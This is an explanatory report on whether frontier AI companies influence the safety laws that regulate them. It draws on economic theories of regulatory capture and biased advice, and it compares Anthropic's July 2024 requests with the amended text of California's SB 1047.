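# Do AI developers shape the safety laws that bind them? Company advice, California's SB 1047 and regulatory capture

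## How AI companies' advice reaches lawmakers

AI safety laws seek to prevent catastrophes, such as a mass-casualty attack or the loss of human control over an AI system, by placing duties on AI developers. They apply mainly to frontier developers, the few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable and expensive models. California's legislature passed one such bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A narrower successor, SB 53, became law in September 2025, and New York's legislature passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, that year.

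The companies that AI safety laws would bind also advise the legislators who write them. These companies send letters to committees, propose wording, publish policy plans and spend money on elections. Legislators have reason to listen, since much of what is known about the newest models comes from the firms that built them, but they also have reason for caution, since those firms would bear the cost of complying. Evidence that a company's advice changed a law does not establish whether the change serves the public.

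### What a safety law requires

SB 53 contains most of the usual parts. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by legislative staff for a hearing on 11 September, describes them. The law covers any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and puts the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework, a written plan for testing their models for catastrophic risks and acting on the results. A risk counts as catastrophic if it could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

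SB 53 lets each developer decide what goes into its safety framework. The law prescribes no particular test or danger threshold, but the state can fine a developer for breaking the rules it has published. Developers must also publish a report with each new model and notify a state office of critical safety incidents within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They may not silence or punish safety staff who report serious dangers. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

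Other bills set these terms differently. The RAISE Act, in the form that passed both houses in New York, gave developers 72 hours to report an incident and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a repeat. SB 1047 went further. As described in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (April 2024), it would have forbidden a developer to train or release a model that still carried an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Some bills also require outside audits, in which an independent body checks whether the developer follows its own plan. SB 53 contained an audit clause for part of the summer of 2025, but the clause was later removed.

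### The path of a California bill

A California bill starts when a senator or Assembly member agrees to be its author. The Office of the Legislative Counsel then drafts the legal text, according to the California Energy Commission's *Overview of Legislative Process*. The idea often comes from outside the legislature. A group that writes a bill and finds a legislator to carry it may appear in the official record as the bill's sponsor. Kroeger (2022), in *Groups as Lawmakers*, found such sponsors on 40% of the bills introduced between 1993 and 2014 and on more than 60% of those that became law. Sponsored bills passed more often than similar unsponsored ones, although groups may just be good at picking ideas that are likely to pass.

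Besides drafting bills, sponsors often write the talking points and take the lead in testifying, according to KQED's *For California's Powerful, Following the Law Often Means Writing It Yourself*. Sponsoring a bill is the earliest way a company can influence it, and probably the most valuable, because everyone who gets involved later has to argue over the sponsor's text. Advocacy groups, including Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, sponsored the two California bills, and no AI company sponsored either.

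After a 30-day wait, the bill goes to one or more policy committees, which hold hearings and can amend it. Companies write letters at this stage, and the staff analysis normally lists who supports and who opposes the bill. Some letters attach conditions. In a support-if-amended letter, a company promises support if the committee makes listed changes, and in an oppose-unless-amended letter, it threatens opposition if the committee does not. Conditional letters make influence easier to trace because they put the company's request on the record before the outcome is known.

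Many companies prefer to speak through a trade association. The Senate Judiciary Committee's April 2024 lists of supporters and opponents of SB 1047 include no major frontier developer, but the listed opponents include the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress. An association signs in its own name, so readers cannot tell from its letter which members pressed for which objection.

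A bill that costs the state money then goes to an appropriations committee. If the cost exceeds a threshold, which is $150,000 in the Assembly and between $50,000 and $150,000 in the Senate, the bill generally goes onto the "suspense file". Twice a year, the committee announces its decisions on hundreds of these bills in quick succession. Bills that survive are often amended. The California Budget & Policy Center, a research group, notes that chairs typically do not explain in public why one bill advances and another dies. An opponent who persuades the right people at this stage may therefore leave no trace.

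The bill then goes to a floor vote, where most bills need 21 of 40 senators or 41 of 80 Assembly members. If it passes, the second house repeats the process, and the first house must agree to any amendments. Throughout, the bill's author can bargain privately with supporters and opponents. Most bills are barely discussed in public before lawmakers act, "often after secret negotiations with lobbyists", according to a CalMatters article reproduced in part in the California State Senate's *What did California lawmakers talk about this year?*

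SB 53 shows that important wording in a bill can change late in the process. After the Senate passed the bill 37–0, the Assembly added the duty to publish safety frameworks, according to the floor analysis in the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025). A committee added audits in July, but amendments on 5 September removed them. Six days later, committee staff analysing the new text warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. The Senate agreed to the Assembly's version on 13 September by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

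The governor can sign a bill, let it become law without a signature, or veto it. The legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each house but almost never does, so a company that has lost in both houses can still stop a bill by persuading the governor to veto it.

SB 53 gives companies three more chances to influence the rules after its signing, in settings that attract much less press than a floor vote. The law requires large developers to describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices" into their frameworks, and the industry writes those practices. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions that decide which companies the law covers. The Office of Emergency Services may name federal laws or guidance documents that count as equivalent to the state's rules.

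Companies that dislike California's rules can also ask Congress to preempt them, which means displacing them with a federal law on the same matter. SB 53 similarly preempts local rules. The digest in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) shows that the law overrides city and county rules adopted in 2025 or later on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

### What "shaping a law" can mean

People who say that a company shaped a law may mean any of four things, and they call for different evidence.

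The mildest form of company advice is supplying facts. A developer tells a committee what its tests can detect, or how long an investigation takes, and the legislator decides what to do with the answer. Few people object to this in principle. In a debate that Chalfant (2026) collected in *Debatable* for the news outlet Semafor, even Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project, a critic of corporate influence, wanted government to gather as much information from companies as it can, though he objected to companies writing the rules. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security answered that officials often know too little to ask the right questions, and that rules written without industry's knowledge might fail or do harm. They disagree about whether a legislator who depends on a company for the facts can still judge independently. When the legislator can't, scholars call it information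 capture, in which a regulated party gains influence by controlling the volume, complexity or source of the technical information that rule-makers rely on.

Getting a bill's wording changed is a more direct form of influence. It is also easier to study, because successive versions of a bill are public and researchers can compare a company's request with the text before and after. Small edits can matter a great deal. When an amendment to SB 53 removed contractors from the definition of a protected employee, outside auditors and the specialists whom developers hire to attack their models lost the bill's whistleblower protection.

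Blocking a bill leaves less of a written record. A governor explains a veto in a message, but no explanation is published when a bill dies on the suspense file. If a legislator expects a fight and decides not to introduce a bill, it never gets a bill number.

Companies can also influence which options lawmakers consider, which is known as agenda-setting. OpenAI did this in April 2026 when it published a blueprint for AI regulation rather than requesting changes to a particular bill. Agenda-setting may not require a request at all. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, told the Judiciary Committee that the bill's duties followed practices that leading developers had pioneered. Those companies had already shown what a safety plan looked like, and the bill made a version of it compulsory.

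### Capture and conflict of interest

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites a broader definition from the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, for whom capture is the process by which special interests affect any form of state intervention. By that definition, every successful industry request is capture, even a request to fix a drafting error. Proving capture under the narrower definition requires showing that the industry acted, that the law changed as a result, and that the public was worse off for it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that the process can be free of corruption, and an official who hears mostly from one side may sincerely come to share its view.

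A conflict of interest is a much weaker claim than regulatory capture. An adviser has one if it stands to gain or lose from the decision it advises on, so every frontier developer that comments on a safety bill has one, whether it supports or opposes the bill. For example, Anthropic argued in its letter supporting SB 53 that the bill would formalise practices that it and other leading developers already followed, and that without a law, competition might push them to cut back. That may well be right, but a rule also costs least for a company that already complies with it. The conflict is a reason to check the advice, but it is not evidence that the advice is good or bad.

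### Why a match does not show a cause

Even if a company asks for a change and the next version of the bill contains it, the company's advice may not have caused the change. To tell whether it did, one would need to know what the law would have said without that advice, which nobody can observe directly. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter for the related warning that a fit between a rule and one group's preferences does not by itself establish capture.

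When a bill changes in the way a company requested, others may have asked for the same change. In its July analysis, *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed the audit requirement because an expert group that Newsom had convened after his veto recommended outside assessment. If a developer that markets itself on safety had asked for audits in June, the match would have looked like influence. The bill's author may also have intended the change all along, or the company may have asked for what it already expected to get. Influence can also be underestimated, since a company that demands ten changes in the hope of winning two will look unsuccessful even if it gets those two.

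Scorecards of wins and losses have the same weakness. CalMatters (2024) took every organisation with a position on at least 25 California bills since January 2023 and checked whether those bills advanced or died as the organisation wished. Labour unions and social justice groups got their way much more often than business groups. But the Democrats who hold large majorities in both chambers probably agreed with the unions to begin with. The method also counts a business group as having lost when a bill it opposed passes, even if the group first got the bill's penalties cut by nine-tenths.

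Official explanations are better evidence than a match between a request and an amendment, but they also leave gaps. The September analysis of SB 53 states outright that the bill had narrowed "to address opposition concerns" and lists the results: no audits, a maximum penalty of $1 million instead of $10 million, and a revenue threshold of $500 million instead of $100 million. It does not identify which opponent obtained which change. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association still objected to the revenue threshold after the amendment. They wanted the law to apply based on a model's risk, not its developer's size, so a higher size threshold moved the bill away from their stated position. Either somebody else asked for it, or the associations' letter is a poor guide to what all the opponents wanted.

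### Two opposite worries

Critics of company advice fear two outcomes. The rules could end up too weak, with audits removed, fines too small to matter, and duties so vague that a company can meet them by describing what it already does. Or they could end up too burdensome for all but the largest firms, which can afford compliance staff and may welcome a law that keeps smaller competitors out.

Both worries came up at SB 1047's first hearings. The Chamber of Progress, an industry association, argued that the bill would entrench the biggest developers. Wiener replied that it applied only to models costing more than $100 million to train and imposed no new duties on the vast majority of startups. The bill also allowed private donations to a planned public computing cluster. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that supported the bill, warned that these donations would probably come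 from the companies the law was meant to restrain.

Of the two fears, the first concerns cuts to penalties and audits, while the second concerns who has to comply and at what cost. A revenue threshold like SB 53's spares small developers the heaviest duties, which should reassure anyone worried about startups. The trade associations still criticized it on safety grounds, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a small developer can build a powerful and possibly dangerous model. The governor's expert group had made the same argument, so large companies' wish to see smaller rivals face the same duties is not enough reason to dismiss it.

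## What economic theory predicts when the regulated give advice

Economists have long suspected that large firms welcome rules that hurt their smaller rivals more than themselves. This is one of several competing theories of how an industry influences its own regulation. In some, the industry pays for the rules it wants. In others, it controls the information lawmakers receive, lends them its staff, or lets a more popular ally make the case. The theories differ on what a company will request and whom it will approach, so the record of a real bill can support one theory and weaken another.

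### Regulation as a purchase

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that an industry normally acquires its own regulation and that the rules work mainly for the industry's benefit. Many readers trace capture theory to this article, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that it never uses the phrase "regulatory capture".

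Stigler assumed that politicians need votes and money, and that voters study a policy only when doing so is worth their time. His leading example was the American limit on oil imports, which by his figures cost the country at least $5 billion a year in higher prices. Each consumer lost too little to justify investigating and fighting the policy, while the refiners gained enough to supply a political party with votes and resources. Stigler took the idea that a compact group organises more easily than a scattered one from the economist Mancur Olson (essay in ProMarket, 2021).

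Stigler also proposed that any industry with enough political power will try to control entry to its market. He reckoned that the refiners would have valued $2.5 billion in cash as highly as the import limits, but a cash subsidy would have attracted new firms, and the refiners would have had to share the money with them. For an example of controlled entry, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

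Stigler's statistical evidence gave his thesis only limited support. In one test, he examined the weight limits that states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking short-haul freight from the railroads. He expected higher limits where farmers owned many trucks, where rail hauls were long and so faced less competition from trucks, and where good roads could bear the weight. These three measures accounted for half of the variation in limits on four-wheel trucks but only a quarter for six-wheel trucks, where chance could easily explain the apparent effect of road quality. Road quality was also a measure of the public's interest in preventing highway damage, so even the four-wheel result could partly reflect motives other than industry pressure. In another test, on when states began to license eleven occupations, only nine of 22 estimated effects were statistically significant,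 and Stigler wrote that the results were not robust.

Stigler named one finding that would contradict his theory: an informed public voting directly for the oil limits. In a legislature, the nearest equivalent would be a small, rich industry that keeps losing to a poorly funded public. But he also classed burdensome regulations as exceptions that the same theory could explain, which makes the theory hard to refute. Another ProMarket essay lists five weaknesses in Stigler's article, starting with overclaiming.

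Frontier developers look like Stigler's compact producers, since they are few, rich and well informed. *Law Proofing the Future* applies his argument and Olson's to AI, and concludes that rules written for a particular technology tend to favour the dominant firms. The California bills fit the theory less well than that conclusion implies, because supporters of regulation were organised too, and advocacy groups sponsored both bills. Stigler also expected small firms to have more weight in politics than in the market. Under the oil import scheme, the smallest refiners received quotas worth 11.4% of their daily input, and the largest 3.8%. A safety law that exempts small developers from its heaviest duties follows the same pattern.

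Sam Peltzman, Stigler's colleague at Chicago, made the theory less one-sided in a 1976 article, *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*. In his model, a politician sets a price *p* to win as much support *M* as possible. Support rises with the industry's profit *π* and falls as consumers pay more. At the politician's best price, the two effects of a small increase cancel out:

*M*ₚ + *M*π · (d*π*/d*p*) = 0

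Here *M*ₚ is the direct change in support from raising the price, which is negative, and *M*π is the support gained from each extra dollar of profit. For the sum to equal zero, profit must still be rising with the price, so the politician sets the price below the one the industry would choose. Near the industry's preferred price, a small cut costs the industry almost nothing and still pleases consumers.

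Peltzman's model predicts that companies win part of what they request in safety laws, and less when voters care about the subject. A law that gave the industry everything despite an attentive and hostile public would be evidence against the model. A compromise is only weak evidence for it, since almost all bargaining ends in compromise.

### Advice from a biased expert

In Stigler's theory, politicians understand the rules they sell, but a legislator who writes an AI safety bill may not know how dangerous the newest models are and may have to ask the company that built them. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much such an adviser can credibly communicate. In their model, an informed adviser talks to a decision-maker whose choice affects them both. Giving advice does not itself make the adviser better or worse off. The decision-maker knows which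 way the adviser leans, but it cannot check the advice or commit in advance to how it will respond.

Suppose a legislature must choose how strict to make a rule, from 0 (no duties) to 1 (the strictest conceivable). The company knows which level would be best for the public, but the legislature considers every level equally likely to be best. Whatever the best level is, the company wants the rule 0.1 lower. Economists call this gap the bias and write it as *b*. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between the rule and its preferred level.

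The company cannot credibly report the exact best level. If the legislature believed its reports, the company would say 0.5 when the best level was 0.6 and get the rule it wanted. Knowing this, the legislature would add 0.1 to whatever it heard. The company would then say 0.4, the legislature would add 0.2, and so on.

The legislature can believe the company if it says only whether the best level is below or above 0.7. The legislature then chooses the middle of the stated range, which is 0.35 for "below" and 0.85 for "above". If the best level is 0.65, the company wants 0.55, which is closer to 0.35 than to 0.85, so it truthfully says "below". If the best level is 0.75, the company wants 0.65, which is closer to 0.85, so it truthfully says "above". If the best level is exactly 0.7, the company wants 0.6, which is 0.25 from both choices, so it has no preference between the two messages.

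The dividing line must be at 0.7. If it were at 0.5, the legislature would set the rule at 0.25 after hearing "below" and at 0.75 after hearing "above". A company that knew the best level was 0.55 would want 0.45, which is closer to 0.25 than to 0.75. It would therefore say "below" even though the best level was above the line, and the legislature would learn to distrust the message.

The same reasoning limits how many different messages can be credible. Each range must be 4*b* narrower than the range below it, as 0.3 is 0.4 narrower than 0.7. Wolitzky (2024) derives the mirror image of this rule, for an adviser who wants a higher number, in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course on game theory. If there are *N* ranges and the top one has width *w*, their widths add up to *Nw* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*, which must equal 1. Since *w* must be positive, 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* must be less than 1. With a bias of 0.1,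 this expression is 0.4 for two messages, which is allowed, but 1.2 for three, which is not. Halving the bias to 0.05 allows a third message. At a bias of 0.25 or more, not even two messages can be credible, so nothing the company says is informative.

Even two crude messages help the legislature. Without advice, it would choose 0.5, with an average squared error of about 0.083. With the two messages, the error falls to about 0.031. The company's own average loss falls by the same amount, so a company is also worse off when its reputation for bias leads to rules that fit the facts badly.

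If the legislature let the company decide, the company would always set the rule 0.1 too low, for a squared error of only 0.01. In this example, the public does better when the company writes the rule than when it only gives advice. SB 53 similarly lets developers write their own safety frameworks. But this result holds only when the bias is small. Once the bias passes about 0.29, the legislature would do better to choose 0.5 without asking for advice. Legislatures rarely know the bias that precisely.

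Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the original proof of Crawford and Sobel's central theorem but supplied a correct one, so the result stands. The model's assumptions are easier to question, because in real hearings lying can damage a company's reputation and outsiders can sometimes check what it says. Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts Crawford and Sobel's approach with an older one in which advisers may withhold facts but cannot lie about them. If a legislature knows that a developer has run a test and could prove the result, it can treat silence as a bad sign. Audits and mandatory publication of test results therefore let a legislature check claims that it would otherwise have to discount.

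The model predicts that when a company has a large known bias and its claims can't be checked, the useful part of its advice will be coarse, such as "this requirement is workable" or "this one is not". It would be strong evidence against the model if legislatures regularly relied on exact, uncheckable figures from such companies and those figures regularly turned out to be right.

### Admissions against interest

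In the example, "above 0.7" is the more informative message because it narrows the best level to a range 0.3 wide, while "below 0.7" leaves a range 0.7 wide. The company wants the legislature to believe that loose rules are enough, so it could say so in almost any situation. It has less to gain by pretending that strict rules are needed.

A legislature can believe a company that says the strictest rule, 1, is necessary, because a company that wants a rule 0.1 below the best level cannot gain by making this claim falsely. If the best level were 1, the company would prefer 0.9. If the best level were 0.95, the company would prefer 0.85, and a lie that led the legislature to choose 1 would leave the company further from its goal than the truth would.

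*Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria* (Chen, Kartik and Sobel, 2008) turns this idea into a test. Crawford and Sobel's game always has an outcome in which the company says nothing useful and the legislature ignores it, and the theory alone does not rule this out. Under the test, an outcome fails if an adviser in the extreme position would gain from being able to prove its position. With a bias of 0.1, a company that knew the best level was 1 would want 0.9. If the legislature ignored all advice and chose 0.5, the company would rather prove the truth and get 1, so the uninformative outcome fails. The outcome with two messages passes because the company gets 0.85, which is closer to 0.9 than 1 is.

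These conclusions depend on knowing whether the company wants looser or stricter rules than the public's best level. If it wanted them 0.1 stricter, perhaps because strict rules would hurt its competitors, the dividing line would move to 0.3 and the credible admission would be that loose rules are enough. A developer's call for regulation is therefore an admission against interest only if the regulation would do the developer more harm than good.

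### What a second adviser adds

A legislature can also consult a second expert. In Krishna and Morgan's *A model of expertise* (2001), the second expert speaks after the first. Consulting both never helps the decision-maker if they are biased in the same direction, but always does if they are biased in opposite directions. Even then, a single exchange cannot reveal everything the experts know, though a longer debate with a chance for rebuttal can.

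If the best level is 0.6 and a company claims that 0.4 would do, a trade association that also wants loose rules has no reason to correct it, but an advocacy group that wants strict rules does. The company has as much reason to expose the group's exaggerations. By this logic, a legislature may learn no more from ten letters by associations that share an interest than from the most credible letter alone.

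Krishna and Morgan assume that both experts know the facts. An advocacy group often does not, because the company holds the relevant test results. Such a group can argue that the company is biased but cannot say what the right answer is. Giving an independent evaluator access to the models would bring practice closer to the theory, unless the evaluator depends on the company for income and comes to share its bias.

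A real bill also settles more than one question. An adviser with a strong overall bias may still be trustworthy on a question the bias doesn't affect. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller who has two goods and cares only about making a sale. The seller can truthfully tell a buyer which good is better, and doing so raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. A developer that opposes all incident reporting could likewise give honest advice on which of two equally costly reporting rules would catch more accidents. Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, proved that when a decision has several dimensions, two or more advisers can in general reveal everything they know, even if their interests conflict sharply with the decision-maker's.

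That optimistic result is fragile. Lu (2017) found that full revelation is impossible if the outcome must hold up when advisers may observe the facts with some error. In his model, consulting advisers with small, opposite biases still helps. Moreno de Barreda (2010), in *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information*, showed that a decision-maker's own information can make an expert's advice less informative. A legislature that hires technical staff may therefore gain less than it expects, because companies may respond by giving it less informative advice.

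### Free staff work for allies

In a 2006 article, *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argued that lobbyists mostly help legislators who already agree with them, rather than changing politicians' minds with money or information as the theories above assume. Legislators care about many issues and have too few staff and hours to work on them all. Lobbyists supply their allies with research, political intelligence, drafting and speeches, and those legislators can then get more done on the issue they share.

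Hall and Deardorff model a legislator who divides a fixed budget of effort between two goals. Free help with one goal acts like a discount on that goal alone, so the legislator makes more progress on it without any change in preferences. The help has to come with expertise in the subject, and it is of no use to a legislator who opposes the goal.

The theory explains why lobbyists spend so much time with legislators who already agree with them, which is puzzling if lobbying is persuasion or bribery. It predicts that a company will concentrate on allies, and that its contact with legislators will affect how hard they work more than how they vote. Evidence that companies mainly lobby opponents, and that those opponents then switch sides, would count against the theory.

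For AI safety bills, this makes influence harder to see. A legislator who accepts a company's draft amendment may have wanted the same thing beforehand, so comparing the legislator's views before and after would show no change. Yet without the company's help, a vague wish might not have become a finished clause. An advocacy group that sponsors a bill and writes the talking points also subsidises an ally. Hall and Deardorff's theory gives no reason to call one subsidy capture and the other public service, since that judgment depends on what the help achieved.

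### Rules that cost rivals more

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), by Steven Salop and David Scheffman, explains how a firm can profit from an increase in its own costs. If a rule raises its rivals' costs by more, the rivals produce less or charge more, and the market price rises. A firm whose costs rise by one cent per unit gains if the price rises by three cents and it keeps its customers. Unlike a price war, this strategy does not require the firm to lose money first.

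Safety rules can have this effect because many of their costs are fixed. Suppose a safety framework, tests and compliance staff cost every developer $5 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $5 billion, and 10% for one that takes in $50 million. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports Peltzman's later view that even regulation with real benefits can reduce competition in this way. One of his examples was the requirement that companies prove new drugs safe and effective, which large firms can handle far better than small innovators. The other was the American banking reforms of 2010, which led many smaller banks to close or sell.

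Some critics make the same charge against AI developers that ask for regulation. In theory, a firm that wants to burden its rivals would ask for rules that impose high fixed costs and apply to small developers, and it would resist exemptions based on size. If a large developer supports a bill that covers only companies its own size, or asks lawmakers to exempt startups, that is evidence against the charge. The developer could still gain on competitors just above the threshold, or on large rivals that have invested less in safety. A request to include small developers does not prove the charge either, since a small company can also build a dangerous model.

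### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle described a related pattern in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Baptist churches supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers benefited because the same laws closed their legal competitors for the day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the ban, and the bootleggers had money to support those politicians. The two groups did not have to meet or know about each other.

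Yandle's theory predicts that lasting regulation will tend to have both kinds of supporter, and that those with a financial interest will shape the details. A well-known American example is the 1977 revision of the Clean Air Act, which in effect made new coal-fired power stations install scrubbers to remove sulphur from their smoke, whatever coal they burned. Environmental groups supported this because they wanted cleaner air, while producers of high-sulphur eastern coal wanted to stop power companies from switching to cleaner western coal, which would often have been a cheaper way to cut pollution.

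When a developer and a safety group support the same AI bill, their alliance fits this pattern, but it would look the same if the developer shared the group's concern. Telling the two explanations apart requires cases where the developer and the group want different versions of the bill. If the developer keeps supporting a version that protects its market after the safety group has objected that that version does less for safety, this is evidence for the theory. It is evidence against the theory if the developer accepts changes that improve safety at its own expense.

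Yandle's framework and Stigler's also share a weakness. Almost every rule benefits some firm, so a determined observer can find a bootlegger behind almost any law. Finding one does not show that the law is bad or that it would have failed without the bootlegger.

### What it takes to prove capture

Carpenter and Moss (2013), in the *Introduction* to their edited volume *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, observe that people often blame capture when regulation disappoints them. They wanted a stricter standard, and New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* gives their definition in full. Regulation is captured only if it shifts consistently or repeatedly from the public interest towards the industry's, and the industry intended the shift and acted to bring it about. The shift can occur in the text of a law or in the way officials apply it.

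By this standard, a weak law that legislators wrote without industry pressure does not count as capture. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, use a similar test for AI. They note that most people who discuss capture in AI mean Stigler's version, in which established firms seek strict rules to keep others out. Their definition also covers companies that lobby to weaken or prevent rules.

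The hardest part of the test is deciding what the public interest is. Carpenter, in an essay for ProMarket, suggests looking at the aims of statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. Researchers can then compare an agency's conduct with those aims. For a bill still moving through a legislature, no such statute exists, and the best substitute is the purpose its author stated at the start. The first draft is a poor substitute because sponsors with their own views helped write it, and an amendment that departs from their wording may serve the stated purpose better.

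Capture also comes in degrees. Under what Carpenter and Moss call weak capture, industry influence makes regulation worse, but the public still gains from having it. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation or an entirely new regime. The review *Regulatory Capture Recaptured* remarks that capture, by their definition, is hard to prove. Few studies have met that standard of proof. In *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) write that generations of research have mostly found that decisions correlate with what an industry wanted. In the closing chapter of the same volume, Moss and Carpenter write that compelling evidence no longer supports the older view that powerful firms always buy their regulators.

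For AI safety bills, the definition comes down to five questions:

1. What public purpose did the bill's author state before the company made its request?
2. Did the wording or the enforcement of the law move away from that purpose and towards what the company wanted?
3. Did the company ask for the change, or work for it in some other way, before the change appeared?
4. Who else wanted the change, and would lawmakers probably have made it without the company?
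5. Has the same thing happened repeatedly, across several amendments or bills?

Readers can often answer the first and third questions from public documents. Answering the second requires judging safety as well as comparing texts, because removing a duty does no harm if the duty would not have worked. The fourth is usually the hardest to answer. A yes to the fifth makes coincidence less likely but does not rule it out.

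## Anthropic's requests on SB 1047 compared with the amended bill

Company influence is easier to test on SB 1047 than on most bills, because a frontier developer made detailed written requests shortly before the text changed. Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, sent its requests on 23 July 2024, and Senator Scott Wiener announced a large set of amendments to his bill on 15 August.

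### The bill as it stood in July 2024

Anthropic's requests addressed the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), as amended on 3 July. The bill covered any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and computing power costing more than $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. From 2027, a new state office could change both operation thresholds, but not the $100 million threshold.

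Before training such a model, a developer had to protect it against theft, build in a way to shut it down, and write a safety framework, which the bill called a "safety and security protocol". The framework had to give "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model with an unreasonable risk of causing a critical harm. Critical harms included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The framework also had to describe specific tests, and the results that would count as safe, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests.

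Before using or releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause a critical harm and had to add safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model. From 2028, an outside auditor would check compliance every year.

Developers would have had to send their safety frameworks to the new office, the Frontier Model Division, report safety incidents to it within 72 hours, and certify their compliance to it every year under penalty of perjury. The division could issue guidance that developers had to "consider", and would advise the state's Attorney General on possible violations. A five-member Board of Frontier Models would supervise it.

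The bill let the Attorney General enforce it in court. From 2026, a developer could be fined up to 10% of the value of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30% for a later one. The first fine could therefore reach about $10 million for a model that only just met the $100 million test, and the state did not have to show that the violation had hurt anyone. A court could also order a developer to shut down or delete a model, but only if the model had already done harm or posed an imminent risk.

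Other sections protected whistleblowers, made cloud companies identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and required cloud companies and developers to publish uniform price lists.

### What Anthropic proposed

Anthropic (2024) addressed its support-if-amended letter to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee. Anthropic promised to support the bill if the committee made all the changes it requested, and said it "may or may not" support the bill if the committee made only some of them.

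In its letter, Anthropic accepted the bill's aim. It argued that private firms lack adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks, so the law should require developers to write a safety framework and be honest about it, and give them a reason to make it work. Anthropic called this the bill's "safety core". It had already applied its own framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to two product launches, so this part of the law would have required little change from the company.

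Anthropic's main objection was to pre-harm enforcement, the state's power to penalise a developer for inadequate precautions before any harm has occurred. It argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Its leaders had spent months on their own policy, and the first product launch under that policy still exposed many ambiguities. Anthropic argued that a state office that had never built a frontier model could easily demand the wrong things.

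Anthropic wanted deterrence instead. Each developer would publish a safety framework, and the state would not decide what went into it. Before a catastrophe, the state could act only if a developer had no framework, ignored its framework or lied about it, or if a catastrophe was imminent. After a catastrophe, a developer whose poor framework had materially contributed would share the liability, even if somebody else had misused the model. Anthropic argued that courts would not blame a laptop's manufacturer if a terrorist used the laptop to plan an attack, because the manufacturer cannot prevent the misuse, but that an AI developer can train a model to refuse.

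### Request by request

The table compares the July text with the enrolled version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), which both houses had passed by 29 August. The first six rows are Anthropic's main requests and the other nine are the ones it called minor. "Granted" means that the final text contains what Anthropic asked for, whatever the reason.

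| Anthropic's request | Bill of 3 July | Final bill | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit pre-harm enforcement to missing or ignored safety frameworks, false statements about them, and imminent catastrophic risks | Fines for any violation, with or without harm; injunctions only after harm or for an imminent risk | Large fines on developers only for violations that cause harm or an imminent risk; injunctions for any violation | Partly granted |
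| After a catastrophe, count the quality of the safety framework in judging "reasonable care" | A factor only in jury instructions that the Frontier Model Division would propose | One of four factors in the law itself | Granted |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division; let the Government Operations Agency raise the coverage threshold | Division under a five-member board | No division; the agency updates thresholds and issues guidance and binding audit rules, under a nine-member board | Partly granted |
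| Delete the uniform pricing rule | Developers and cloud companies must publish uniform prices | No such rule | Granted |
| Delete the checks on cloud customers | Cloud companies must identify customers who buy enough computing power to train a covered model | Same duty, with lower maximum fines and a privacy clause | Refused |
| Protect only whistleblowers who report false statements or breaches of the safety framework | Protection for reports of any breach of the developer's safety duties, or of an unreasonable risk from any model | Same scope | Refused |
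| Expect less precise and reproducible test plans | Before training, name tests and passing results in enough detail for others to repeat them | Before training, describe a testing procedure; before release, keep repeatable records where reasonably possible | Partly granted |
| Make clear that outsiders may test a model before the developer has finished its own tests | Developer must assess the model before any use | Exemption for training and "reasonable evaluation" | Granted |
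| Remove perjury and criminal penalties | Yearly certificate under penalty of perjury | Signed statement of compliance, without the perjury clause | Granted |
| Exclude US military and intelligence operations from "critical harm", and drop the catch-all for other grave harms | No exclusion; catch-all included | No exclusion; catch-all included; new exemption for strict conflicts with federal contracts | Refused |
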